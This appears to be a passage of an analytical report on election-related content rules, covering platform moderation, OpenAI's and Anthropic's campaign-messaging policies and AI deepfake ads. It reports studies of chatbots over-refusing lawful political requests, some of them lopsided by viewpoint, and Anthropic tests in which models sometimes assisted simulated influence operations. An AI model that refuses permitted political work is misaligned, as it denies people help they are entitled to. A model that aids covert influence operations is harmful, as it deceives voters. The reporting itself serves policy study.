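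The public interest in the Vance dossier is debatable. It listed Vance's perceived weaknesses, including his opposition to aid for Ukraine, and Klippenstein said its contents were publicly verifiable. This suggests that voters lost little information when the platforms blocked it. But a campaign's private view of its candidate's weaknesses is news, and if the facts were already public, the leak could hardly have done much damage.

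The case for letting people share the dossier seems stronger. Iran's theft of it is a good reason to remove the hackers' accounts and label the document, as Twitter's revised rule of October 2020 provided, but a much weaker reason to stop a journalist who was not working with them from sharing it. X could have asked Klippenstein to link to a copy without the Social Security number. That would have been a content rule, but a narrow one that did not require X to decide anything about Iran.

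An AI company faces a similar choice when a user uploads a leaked file and asks for a summary. A ban on hacked material would block reporters and curious voters as well as the hackers, and the company usually can't tell how the user got the file.

### The origin of Covid

In February 2021 Facebook added several claims about Covid to the list of those it removed, including that the virus was man-made and that vaccines were ineffective or toxic, the Associated Press (2021) reported. In late May it stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts, according to AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021).

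The reversal followed a Wall Street Journal report that three scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had gone to a hospital in late 2019 with symptoms consistent with Covid. Support for a fuller investigation was also growing in Washington (GigaLaw's *Facebook to Stop Banning Posts Claiming Covid-19 Virus Man-Made* mentions both). Neither development showed that the virus was man-made. Facebook lifted the ban because that question was unresolved, although it had also been unresolved in February.

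The wording of the ban made things worse because "man-made" is easily confused with "leaked from a lab". The claims are different, since a natural virus could escape from a laboratory that was studying it. Yet AFP described the policy as a ban on posts suggesting that Covid had emerged from a laboratory. If a news agency confused the two claims, some users and moderators probably did too.

A content rule turns a factual judgment into an instruction, and the moderators who apply it thousands of times cannot reconsider the judgment. While the rule is in force, the platform may also remove posts that would help show the judgment is wrong. The danger is greatest while evidence is still coming in, which is often when people most want a rule.

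Facebook put claims about vaccines and claims about the origin of Covid on the same list for removal, although the strength of the evidence against them differed greatly. By February 2021 large trials had shown that the main vaccines worked, and a person who believed otherwise might refuse one and die. Mistaken beliefs about the virus's origin did less direct harm, although they may have encouraged hostility toward people of Chinese descent. Facebook could have kept removing the claims about vaccines while labeling those about the origin as unproven.

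Even a well-founded rule can become unnecessary. Fortune (2022) reported that in July 2022 Meta was questioning whether it still needed to police Covid posts as thoroughly, because life was returning to normal in many countries with high vaccination rates. It added that this was not true everywhere, so one global rule might be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

An AI company might have to correct such a mistake in a trained model as well as in a written rule, and the model may have learned its facts months before a user asks about them. But unlike a moderator with a list, the model can explain the competing evidence in its answer.

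### The case for content rules

The most obvious strength of content rules is speed. Investigators took years to confirm who had spread the Louisiana chemical hoax, but officials could tell almost immediately that there had been no chemical incident. Similarly, anyone can check a post with the wrong election date against the official calendar, and the post clearly harms a voter who believes it, whether the author is a foreign agent or a confused neighbor.

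The remedy also matters because a mistaken label, which leaves the post readable, does less harm than a mistaken block. Between October 27 and November 11, 2020, Twitter labeled about 300,000 tweets as disputed and potentially misleading about the election, or 0.2% of all US election-related tweets. It put a stronger warning on 456 of these and limited how users could share them. Dorsey testified that about 74% of the people who viewed the labeled tweets saw them after Twitter had added a label or warning. The company also estimated that users shared them with a comment 29% less often, partly because they saw a prompt first. These are Twitter's own estimates, and they do not show how many labels were correct or whether anyone changed their mind.

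Better evidence exists on fact-checking at Facebook. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), Cage, Gallo and colleagues worked with the news agency AFP, one of Facebook's partners, from December 2021 to June 2023. One of the researchers joined AFP's French fact-checking team and recorded the stories proposed at its daily meetings. The study then compared the stories the team checked with similar ones it did not check.

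Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8%, and all of the effect came from stories the team rated "False". Users deleted more than twice as many posts in the stories that AFP checked, and people whose posts appeared in those stories became less likely to share misinformation later. The comparison is imperfect, because AFP sometimes left a story alone when it could not find definitive evidence, and such stories may spread differently. Still, an 8% reduction is useful for a measure that left the posts online, though it is hardly enough to stop a popular rumor.

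### Meta's retreat from fact-checking

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would end this program in the United States. The partnership had lasted eight years, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025). Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported that he gave no evidence for this.

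Meta replaced the program with its own version of X's Community Notes. Meta publishes a volunteer's note only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate the note as helpful. Unlike a fact-checker's "false" rating, a note does not lead Meta to show the post to fewer people.

Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (updated in June 2026). The change mostly affected false posts that Meta had labeled and demoted but had not removed.

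Meta reported that by September 2026 its Community Notes program had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) pointed out that this is about one published note for every 28 contributors. He coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has a stake in the argument, but his arithmetic is right. Contributors may have written many more notes that never won enough agreement to be published. On X, whose system Meta copied, only about 10% of notes are published.

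Meta also says that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as US fact-checkers used to label. But they are not the same posts. Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program was newer than X's and needed time.

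The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US election under the new system. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote and used an AI model to sort them by topic. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, which is an improvement because their posts had been off limits to Meta's fact-checkers. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. Mantzarlis helped set up the fact-checking program in 2016, so he is not a neutral judge, though Indicator's subscribers can access his data.

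None of these figures measures how far false stories travel now compared with 2024. Indicator says viral hoaxes have resurged since the change. That is plausible given the French results, but a measured comparison would be more convincing.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) studied notes on X and concluded that volunteers cannot produce high-quality notes without professional fact-checking. If Meta's cuts put fact-checkers out of business, the notes could get worse.

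In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where its fact-checking program still operates. The Oversight Board urged it to keep both notes and fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). In an earlier opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board warned that notes might appear too late and in too small numbers to deal with harmful misinformation. It also worried that covert networks could join as contributors and vote for misleading notes, and advised Meta to hold off at first in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. With notes, Meta doesn't have to decide what is true, but it would still have to find the fake accounts among the people voting.

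## Campaign messages: how OpenAI and Anthropic came to differ

Most campaign messages are open about their source and contain no falsehoods. For example, a candidate's staff write a fundraising email, put the candidate's name on it and send it to thousands of people. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibited customers from using their models for this kind of work. OpenAI still prohibits it if the messages count as "scaled". Anthropic now allows it, provided the campaign does not deceive anyone about the facts or about who is speaking.

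### OpenAI's first bans

In 2022 OpenAI's content rules banned material meant to influence the political process or to serve a campaign. In March 2023 the company switched to banning particular uses. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, these included producing campaign materials in high volumes, targeting them at specific demographic groups, and building chatbots that provided campaign information, advocated or lobbied. A candidate could now ask for help with a speech to a general audience, but not for a thousand emails or for one flyer aimed at retired men.

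The new rule soon led to a dispute between OpenAI and FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells software to lobbyists and advocacy groups. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* traced the dispute to how FiscalNote had described two of its products, VoterVoice and SmartCheck. VoterVoice helps well-funded interests send elected officials hundreds of millions of targeted messages about legislation. SmartCheck uses ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, including subject lines and the number of links. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, and FiscalNote edited its announcement.

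Both products help fill a legislator's inbox, so OpenAI was presumably distinguishing advising on a message from mass-producing it. The word "grassroots" also adds a judgment about actors, but a weak one, because an astroturfing agency would call its client grassroots too.

OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text about elections or lobbying, which would have enforced only part of the rule. In August 2023 the Washington Post tested another part by asking ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT answered both requests immediately. In the first, it urged the women to "prioritize economic growth, job creation, and a safe environment for your family".

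A classifier that looks for volume would not flag two short messages. The replies were also bland enough that a later reader might not guess they broke a rule, because the violation was in the prompts. OpenAI can see prompts, so detecting violations should have been easier for it than for a social network. But Kim Malfacini, an OpenAI employee, told the Post that the company did not want to block useful material such as disease-prevention campaigns. A prompt asking for a message that encourages women in their 40s to get a mammogram differs from the Trump prompt by only a few words. So the model has to judge whether the content is political before it can enforce a rule against targeting.

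### Dean.Bot

OpenAI explained the ban in a January 2024 blog post. The post, as quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, said the company was "still working to understand" how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion and would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more. In an interview broadcast by Connecticut Public (2024), a reporter described this as asking campaigns to hold off while the company figured out the threats to democracy.

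The same month, OpenAI enforced the ban against Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. A start-up called Delphi had built it for a super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums supporting a candidate but may not coordinate that spending with the campaign. Voters could ask the bot questions, and it carried a disclaimer that it was an AI tool and not Phillips. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account a few days before the New Hampshire primary. It told the Post that the developer had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating someone without consent.

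*OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the super PAC planned to try again with an open-source model. "Misinformation" is an odd word for this case, since the bot told voters it was a bot. The stronger objection is that it answered questions in Phillips's voice and might have said things he disagreed with. A rule requiring the candidate's consent would have addressed that objection, but OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots would have stopped the bot even if Phillips had approved every answer.

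Around the same time, Mozilla tested an ordinary ChatGPT subscription and had personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. The ban was thus easiest to enforce against people who worked in the open, such as Delphi, which had built a public product that newspapers wrote about. Someone generating targeted ads in a private chat had little reason to worry about enforcement.

### "Scaled campaign messaging"

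OpenAI currently bans what it calls "scaled campaign messaging". The ban applies whether the advocacy is direct or implied, and the message can be text, audio or images. OpenAI gives examples of what the ban covers and what it doesn't.

| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Drafting or editing a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver | Creating campaign emails, texts, posts, comments, ads or robocalls at scale |
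| Brainstorming slogans that a person will use | Tailoring campaign messages to individuals or groups of voters |
| Summarizing polls and research for internal use | Assessing which voter or donor should receive which message |
| Analyzing data for budgets, operations and policy | Running a public chatbot that talks to voters, donors or reporters |
| Coding, compliance, accessibility and cybersecurity | Connecting campaign messages to outside distribution tools |

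The rule covers all users, so OpenAI does not have to determine whether anyone belongs to an official campaign. Tailored messages are prohibited even if a person reviews each one before it is sent. This is unusual, because AI companies often treat human review as a safeguard. Anthropic, for example, requires a qualified person to check some medical and legal advice. A reviewer can catch mistakes in a campaign's messages, but OpenAI wants to limit how many there are and how closely they fit each recipient, which review does not change.

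OpenAI gives no number for "scaled", and its examples suggest that the means of delivery matters more than the size of the audience. A candidate can use ChatGPT to write a speech for a stadium but might not be allowed to use it for an email to 200 supporters. One possible reason is that a speaker can be in only one place at a time, while a campaign can send any number of emails. But a campaign could ask for a speech and paste the text into an email, and OpenAI probably wouldn't find out.

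The definition excludes issue advocacy unless the message also takes a side on a candidate, party or ballot measure. A post complaining that data centers raise electricity bills would therefore not count as campaigning, although OpenAI separately prohibits lobbying and astroturfing.

OpenAI also applies its view of political persuasion to its own business. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) ruled out political ads on its platform for this election cycle, and in October the company confirmed that both restrictions were still in place. Giving up some advertising revenue makes it harder to argue that the campaign rule is only for show.

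### How campaigns used ChatGPT in 2026

In September 2026 the Washington Post reviewed campaign finance filings and tested ChatGPT again. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) reproduces much of the article. The Post found 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the election cycle. About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid the company. The largest political customer, the Republican National Committee, had spent roughly $9,700.

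Campaigns can pay for ChatGPT without breaking any rule, since they may use it for research, planning and speeches. Only two candidates said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. A third disclosed using AI to personalize messages or create synthetic media but did not name the software. These figures are probably too low, because staff can use free or personal accounts that don't appear in filings. Eric Wilson, a Republican digital strategist, told the Post that people mostly use AI to write their emails, ads and scripts, but that no one is going to publicize it. Campaigns have a reason not to, since studies have found that voters trust a message less if they know AI generated it.

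In late July and early August, the Post asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. In early September it refused the same prompt, saying it could not draft political messages targeted at a demographic group such as moms. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards in between, but chance could also explain the difference. ChatGPT also wrote the Post an email soliciting donations to a particular candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

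The rule's lack of clarity may partly explain the email results. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes campaign emails, but its definition requires scale, and it separately allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for "everyday writing". A conscientious employee given the same instructions might also hesitate over one email. The texts aimed at mothers were a clearer violation. ChatGPT still wrote them the first time, three years after the Post's first test found the same weakness.

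Inconsistent refusals do little to limit a determined campaign, which can just ask again. They mainly stop people who accept the first answer, who are probably the users least likely to cause trouble.

Wilson also thought it made no sense that OpenAI let a campaign use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. OpenAI could reply that a few staff members read a policy draft, while thousands of people may see a post. That difference justifies a limit on mass distribution better than a refusal to help word a single post.

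Most consultants seem to work largely within the rule. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57% said they used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier, and they used it mainly for internal tasks. Consultants told the Post they expected campaigns to leave more of the AI-generated advertising to super PACs as the election approached, as campaigns already do with negative ads. OpenAI's rule also applies to super PACs, but a candidate who hands over this work no longer has to answer for how it is done, and voters may find it harder to know whom to blame.

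### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic began with a broader ban than OpenAI's. Its June 2024 policy barred customers from advocating for any "candidate, party, issue or position". It also prohibited lobbying, including communicating with officials to sway opinion on specific legislation. Anthropic made no exception for small numbers of messages or for people speaking under their own names.

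This content rule applied to every user. It would have barred all four customers from getting their sentence about data centers and electricity bills. Margaret McIntyre could not have used Claude for her leaflets against a school tax, even if she had signed them. Read literally, the rule also covered a student's persuasive essay about the minimum wage, though I doubt Anthropic ever meant to punish a student for that.

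Anthropic announced a change in August 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had considered the broad ban appropriate because the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown. Users had told the company that the ban also limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 15, 2025, Anthropic instead prohibited uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. It published no figures on how many legitimate requests Claude had refused under the old rule, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

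Anthropic's targeting rule was somewhat narrower than OpenAI's, covering "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Using a database to decide what to tell each mother would have broken it, but a general appeal to mothers would not obviously have done so.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced another revision. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the new version drops the targeting rule. The revision took effect on November 12, nine days after the midterm elections, so campaigns had to follow the old rule until voting was over. Nobody yet knows how the new version will work during a national election in the United States.

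The revision also combined rules on deception from several parts of the policy. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the new section applies to any deceptive activity, political or commercial. The company had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The section prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsors and networks of outlets that conceal their common source. Most of these rules target behavior, and they apply equally to a political consultant and a company that buys fake reviews.

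Most of Anthropic's remaining rules specific to politics are in a separate section on elections. A campaign may not send automated messages to voters or officials at scale if it conceals their artificial origin. OpenAI prohibits mass campaign messages even when they are honest, whereas Anthropic sets no limit on how many openly labeled messages a campaign may send.

Anthropic says its policy focuses on how people use its products and excludes no industry outright. The customer's identity still matters in some cases, because the company has regional limits and may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers. The election section also keeps the broad content rule against false or misleading political information.

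Anthropic also lowered its enforcement standard. Rijo notes that the company used to reserve the right to act if it "learned" that a customer had violated the policy, and may now act if it "suspects" a violation. Deception is hard to prove, so a company that relies on a rule against it has good reason to want a lower standard. But this will also produce more mistakes, such as treating a volunteer who drafts messages for several real supporters as if she had invented those supporters. In such a case, a warning is a much better first response than a ban, and the new policy explicitly lists warnings.

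### What Anthropic's election tests show

Anthropic's April 2026 tests measured how well two models followed the previous version of its election rules. The main test had 600 requests, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong. Anthropic did not say whether Sonnet 4.6 refused a legitimate request or complied with a harmful one.

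Including legitimate requests makes the test much more useful, because a model that refused every political request would get a perfect score on the harmful half but zero on the legitimate half. The results are good evidence that the models no longer routinely refuse ordinary campaign work and that they recognize plainly harmful requests.

But the test is too small to rule out a significant number of wrongful stops, because legitimate requests are so much more common than harmful ones. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the election rules, a ratio of roughly 250 to one.

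If a model wrongly refused one in 250 legitimate requests, it would wrongly refuse about as many requests as there were violations to catch. Yet it would still have a 30% chance of getting through 300 legitimate test requests without a mistake. Testing with thousands of legitimate prompts would give a better estimate of the error rate, particularly if some came from outside groups such as campaign staff and advocacy organizations.

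The figure for violations is uncertain, since 0.002% of a sample of 250,000 conversations is at most about five. It also includes only violations that the analysis could recognize, and it covers the consumer app, while an agency running an automated operation might use Anthropic's developer platform. After the election, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that misuse had remained rare, even though conversations about elections or voting rose to more than 5% of the US total on Election Day. That finding is reassuring about typical users but can't tell us much about a careful operator whose requests look typical.

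The scores were lower in the simulated influence operations, where even Opus 4.7 failed 6% of the time. A real operator can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed about 46% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, though, and each failed attempt gives Anthropic's classifiers and investigators more activity to notice. The scores are therefore a better guide to how far Anthropic can rely on the model alone than to how many operations will get past all its defenses.

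Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic thought even these two would still need substantial human direction. It has since released stronger models, so this may soon change.

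This last test supports the concern behind OpenAI's rule. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, warned that increasingly autonomous agents could make the cost of running deceptive campaigns collapse. Today, an agency impersonating forty people has to keep track of forty stories. If software can do that work, it will be even harder to tell from the number of messages how many people are behind them.

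### Two requests under both policies

Suppose a volunteer supports a ballot measure to fund a new library. She gives a chatbot a few facts about each of 40 neighbors and asks for 40 emails that she will sign with her own name and send from her own account. An agency working for the same measure asks the chatbot for one speech by a local nurse who does not exist, and plans to have an actor read it at a public hearing. Something similar happened in New Orleans, where paid actors spoke in favor of a power plant at city hearings.

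| Request | OpenAI's policy | Anthropic's policy | What the company would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty emails signed by the volunteer | Prohibits | Allows | Forty tailored messages for a ballot measure |
| One speech for an invented nurse | Prohibits | Prohibits | An ordinary request for a speech |

The volunteer's request seems to break OpenAI's rule, though she might argue that 40 emails are not "scaled". The rule specifically covers individualized campaign messages for distribution, and it applies to everyone, whether or not a human reviews the messages. Anthropic's policy allows her request as long as the emails are accurate, because she is a real person who is open about her views. That might change if she had Claude automatically email 40,000 voters and answer their replies in her name, since those messages would hide the fact that a machine was writing them.

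The agency can't rely on OpenAI's permission to draft speeches, because OpenAI also prohibits fake testimonials and other astroturfing. Anthropic prohibits both the invented nurse, as a fake persona, and concealing the agency's role. Both companies' written policies get this case right.

In practice, both companies' chatbots would probably write the speech, because a real nurse who wanted help with her remarks would type much the same request. A chatbot that demanded proof of her job and address would be very frustrating to use. So both companies' rules would miss the agency, and only OpenAI's would stop the volunteer.

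The comparison favors OpenAI more if the agency wants speeches for 40 invented residents. OpenAI can refuse because of the number alone. Anthropic needs some evidence that the residents are invented, although a request for 40 life stories would usually be strong evidence. If the agency spreads the work across 40 accounts, either company would first have to discover that the accounts are connected.

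### The argument for limiting scale

Volume is easier to detect than deceit, so OpenAI does not need to know who a user is, what they intend or whether a claim is true. It can treat both parties alike and act before an operation publishes anything, when there may be no evidence of deception yet.

Honest messages can also do some harm when sent in large numbers. A legislator who gets 5,000 copies of a form letter knows that each sender put in very little effort. If a chatbot writes 5,000 different letters, the legislator may think that 5,000 people each wrote their own and overestimate how strongly they feel, even if every signature is genuine. A rule against fake personas would not prevent this, though Anthropic's rule on automated messages might if the campaign sent them automatically and hid the use of AI.

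OpenAI's other argument is that society needs time to adapt. This was more persuasive in January 2024, when the company said it was still learning how well its tools could persuade individual voters. Almost three years later, it gives no date or finding that would end the restriction. If it has learned more about personalized persuasion, publishing the results would help campaigns and voters judge whether the rule is still justified.

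Restricting campaign messages burdens some users more than others. A well-funded party can hire writers or buy another company's software, but a volunteer may have no equally good alternative. Katie Harbath, a consultant and former Meta executive, told the Post that campaigns can be at a "huge disadvantage" if they don't use AI in material for voters. A rule that some campaigns ignore therefore penalizes those that comply, especially when enforcement is as erratic as the Post found.

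OpenAI could keep much of the benefit by treating volume as a reason to review an account more closely rather than refuse. The volunteer would get her emails, perhaps after confirming that she was the sender, and the agency would have to explain its 40 residents. These reviews would cost more than automatic refusals and would require OpenAI to read more of its customers' political work, which some of them would dislike.

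### The argument for targeting deception

Anthropic's rule prohibits the part of the agency's plan that most people would consider wrong. Voters can discount a message when they know it comes from a campaign, but not when the campaign attributes it to an invented nurse. The rule also resembles the laws that American courts are most willing to uphold, such as those that prohibit fraud or require election ads to name their sponsors. And it lets honest campaigns save money on writing, which probably matters most to candidates who have little.

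Its weakness is that the company has to find the deception. By banning fake personas, the company will catch careless operators, such as the French agency behind the 70 news sites, but fewer of those who reveal nothing beyond what they need written. Nobody outside the company can measure how much it misses.

Dropping the targeting rule is harder to defend than dropping the ban on advocacy. Campaigns have always talked to parents about schools and retirees about taxes, and choosing what to emphasize is not deceptive. But a message built around one voter's debts or recent divorce is different, even if it is true and the campaign signs it. Anthropic itself gave invasiveness as a reason for its restrictions in 2025. Its privacy rules still prohibit obtaining private information such as health data without permission. However, American campaigns can legally buy a great deal of information about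 voters, and the current policy has no general rule against using it to decide what to tell each of them.

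## Refused political requests and deepfake campaign ads

Google restricted its chatbot's answers to voters, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic limited what campaigns could write. In December 2023, Google announced that Bard, later renamed Gemini, would answer only some questions about the 2024 elections. It began applying the restriction worldwide in March 2024. When people asked about a candidate, the chatbot suggested they try Google Search. Gemini was still refusing political questions in March 2025, four months after the US presidential election.

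Google's restriction on election questions was a content rule triggered by topic. Google had a decent reason for it, since chatbots often got facts wrong and a person given the wrong registration deadline can lose the chance to vote. But the rule also blocked harmless questions, and it did little about influence operations, which rarely need basic election facts from a chatbot.

By June 2026 Google had dropped much of the restriction. In a quick test, Bernard found that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google's search engine, responded to election questions. Google still left AI-written answers about elections out of ordinary search results, so the remaining restriction mostly affected people who had not asked for an AI's answer.

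OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the same risk by sending users to better sources. OpenAI gave ChatGPT voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials, and added links to official sites. Claude shows a banner that links to the same nonprofit's voter guide. Anthropic also tested two Claude models on more than 600 questions about the midterms, and they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but an answer with an official link usually helps a voter more than a refusal.

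### Tests of lawful but controversial requests

Refusals also affected people who wanted help making an argument. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, tested six chatbots for *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), including early versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers later wrote in a report by FIRE, an American free speech group, that they had used 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the time.

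The refusals were lopsided. The Future of Free Speech found that the chatbots would not write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's sports, though most would write one supporting it. Both positions are lawful and common, but arguing to exclude a group looks more like hate speech than arguing to include it. A model trained to avoid hate speech may therefore refuse only one side, even if nobody at the company intended that. The prompts also covered the theory that Covid leaked from a laboratory, which is close to a claim that Facebook banned and later allowed.

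When the researchers repeated the tests in 2025, the refusal rate had fallen to about 25%. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), a larger study of eight chatbots, also noted that some models had become more open. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often chatbots refuse ordinary political requests, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects and some prompts asked for what they called "soft" hate speech. A few of those refusals may have been reasonable. The models in the first round are also long obsolete.

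The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found a different imbalance in a July 2026 test that asked models for flyers and poems containing political criticism. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about countries with restrictive ones. The Board suggested that the models might be inadvertently spreading those governments' restrictions. The refusals might also be meant to keep users out of trouble, but exiles from those countries get the same refusals without needing the protection.

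### Why refusals count as bias

OpenAI and Anthropic now count refusals against a model when they measure its political bias. Bernard questioned this, because declining to discuss a subject does not obviously favor anyone. A chatbot that refused to discuss abortion with anyone would at least treat both sides the same.

Anthropic gives Claude requests that express views from across the political spectrum and checks whether it engages equally well with each. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly. If a model writes an essay for gun control but refuses to write one against it, there is no second essay to grade, so a test that ignored refusals would leave out the most lopsided result. A model that refused both essays would look perfectly balanced even though it helped no one who asked.

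Political pressure probably matters too, since the "woke AI" accusation against Anthropic gave companies good reason to publish a number. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt saw the accusation as part of a wider campaign that also targeted broadcasters and universities. But the refusals on transgender athletes were a problem well before that campaign, and a measure can be useful even if a company adopted it partly to protect itself.

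In April 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It has published its method and data so others can repeat the test. It is also working with The Future of Free Speech and two other groups on a broader review of how its models handle free expression.

A low refusal rate is still a poor goal by itself. Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI will readily endorse candidates. The chatbot would do well on a test that only counted refusals, but many voters would object to being told whom to support.

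### A real quote in an invented performance

So far the problem has been that content rules block too much. But for some fabricated videos, only a content rule would apply.

On October 17, 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republicans to the US Senate, posted a 30-second video about the government shutdown. In it, an AI-generated version of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) traced the line to an article by Punchbowl News, a political news site, where it appeared only as text. Schumer had gone on to say that his party had prepared for a fight over health care. In context, he sounds much more pleased with the Democrats' strategy than with the shutdown.

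The committee replied that these were Schumer's own words and that the video let voters see "how proud he is of his shutdown". But the video shows that pride mostly through the grin, which the committee made up. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the committee could have put the quote over a photograph of Schumer, as campaigns often do.

An actor rule would stop this video only if a company was willing to turn away a major party's campaign committee. A rule against fake accounts or hidden sponsors wouldn't apply, because the committee posted the video under its own name and logo. A rule against impersonation comes closer, but nobody was posing as Schumer to hide who had made the ad. The objection is to the video's content, which shows something that never happened. OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages covers video, so it could apply to an ad like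 this one, but it would apply equally to an ad that used real footage.

The committee went further in March 2026 with a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* describes an 85-second ad in which a lifelike fake Talarico reads out his old tweets about race, religion and transgender issues. The tweets are real, but between them the fake Talarico admires his own work with added remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching". A person familiar with the committee's thinking said it had only visualized his real words, but had no comment on the added ones. In its published script, the NRSC calls the ad a "dramatic reading", which fairly describes the tweets but not the commentary.

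In September Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released "King James", an ad that shows Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue that begins "In the beginning, God was nonbinary". Talarico never gave this speech, though he had said much of what was in it. According to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), he had called God nonbinary and later explained that he meant God transcends gender. He had also called himself "a Christian who hates Christianity", but the ad left out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because of Jesus' teachings.

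The Advocate is an LGBTQ publication. *Ken Paxton finally hits back* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, said Paxton was using "James Talarico's own words". Both headlines are partly right. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) reported that the campaign based the ad on real remarks but changed some of the wording. Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, also found that the fake Talarico repeated several real statements, some without their context.

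Texas criminalizes deceptive political deepfakes, but only in the 30 days before an election. Paxton, the state's attorney general, released his ad about eight weeks before the vote.

### The scale in the 2026 midterms

By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made at least partly with AI, with total spending of about $20 million. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by October 11 the group had found 220 such ads and spending had passed $137 million. The group had detected less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. After the election, Deck (2026) put the total at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter.

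More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no disclosure that they used AI. That figure includes ads that used AI for mundane purposes, such as stock footage of a handshake, so it doesn't measure how many were deceptive. The true share without disclosure could well be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which only turns up ads that have one. They also followed news reports and looked for AI visuals themselves, but Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* acknowledges that they catch the obvious deepfakes and miss subtler uses.

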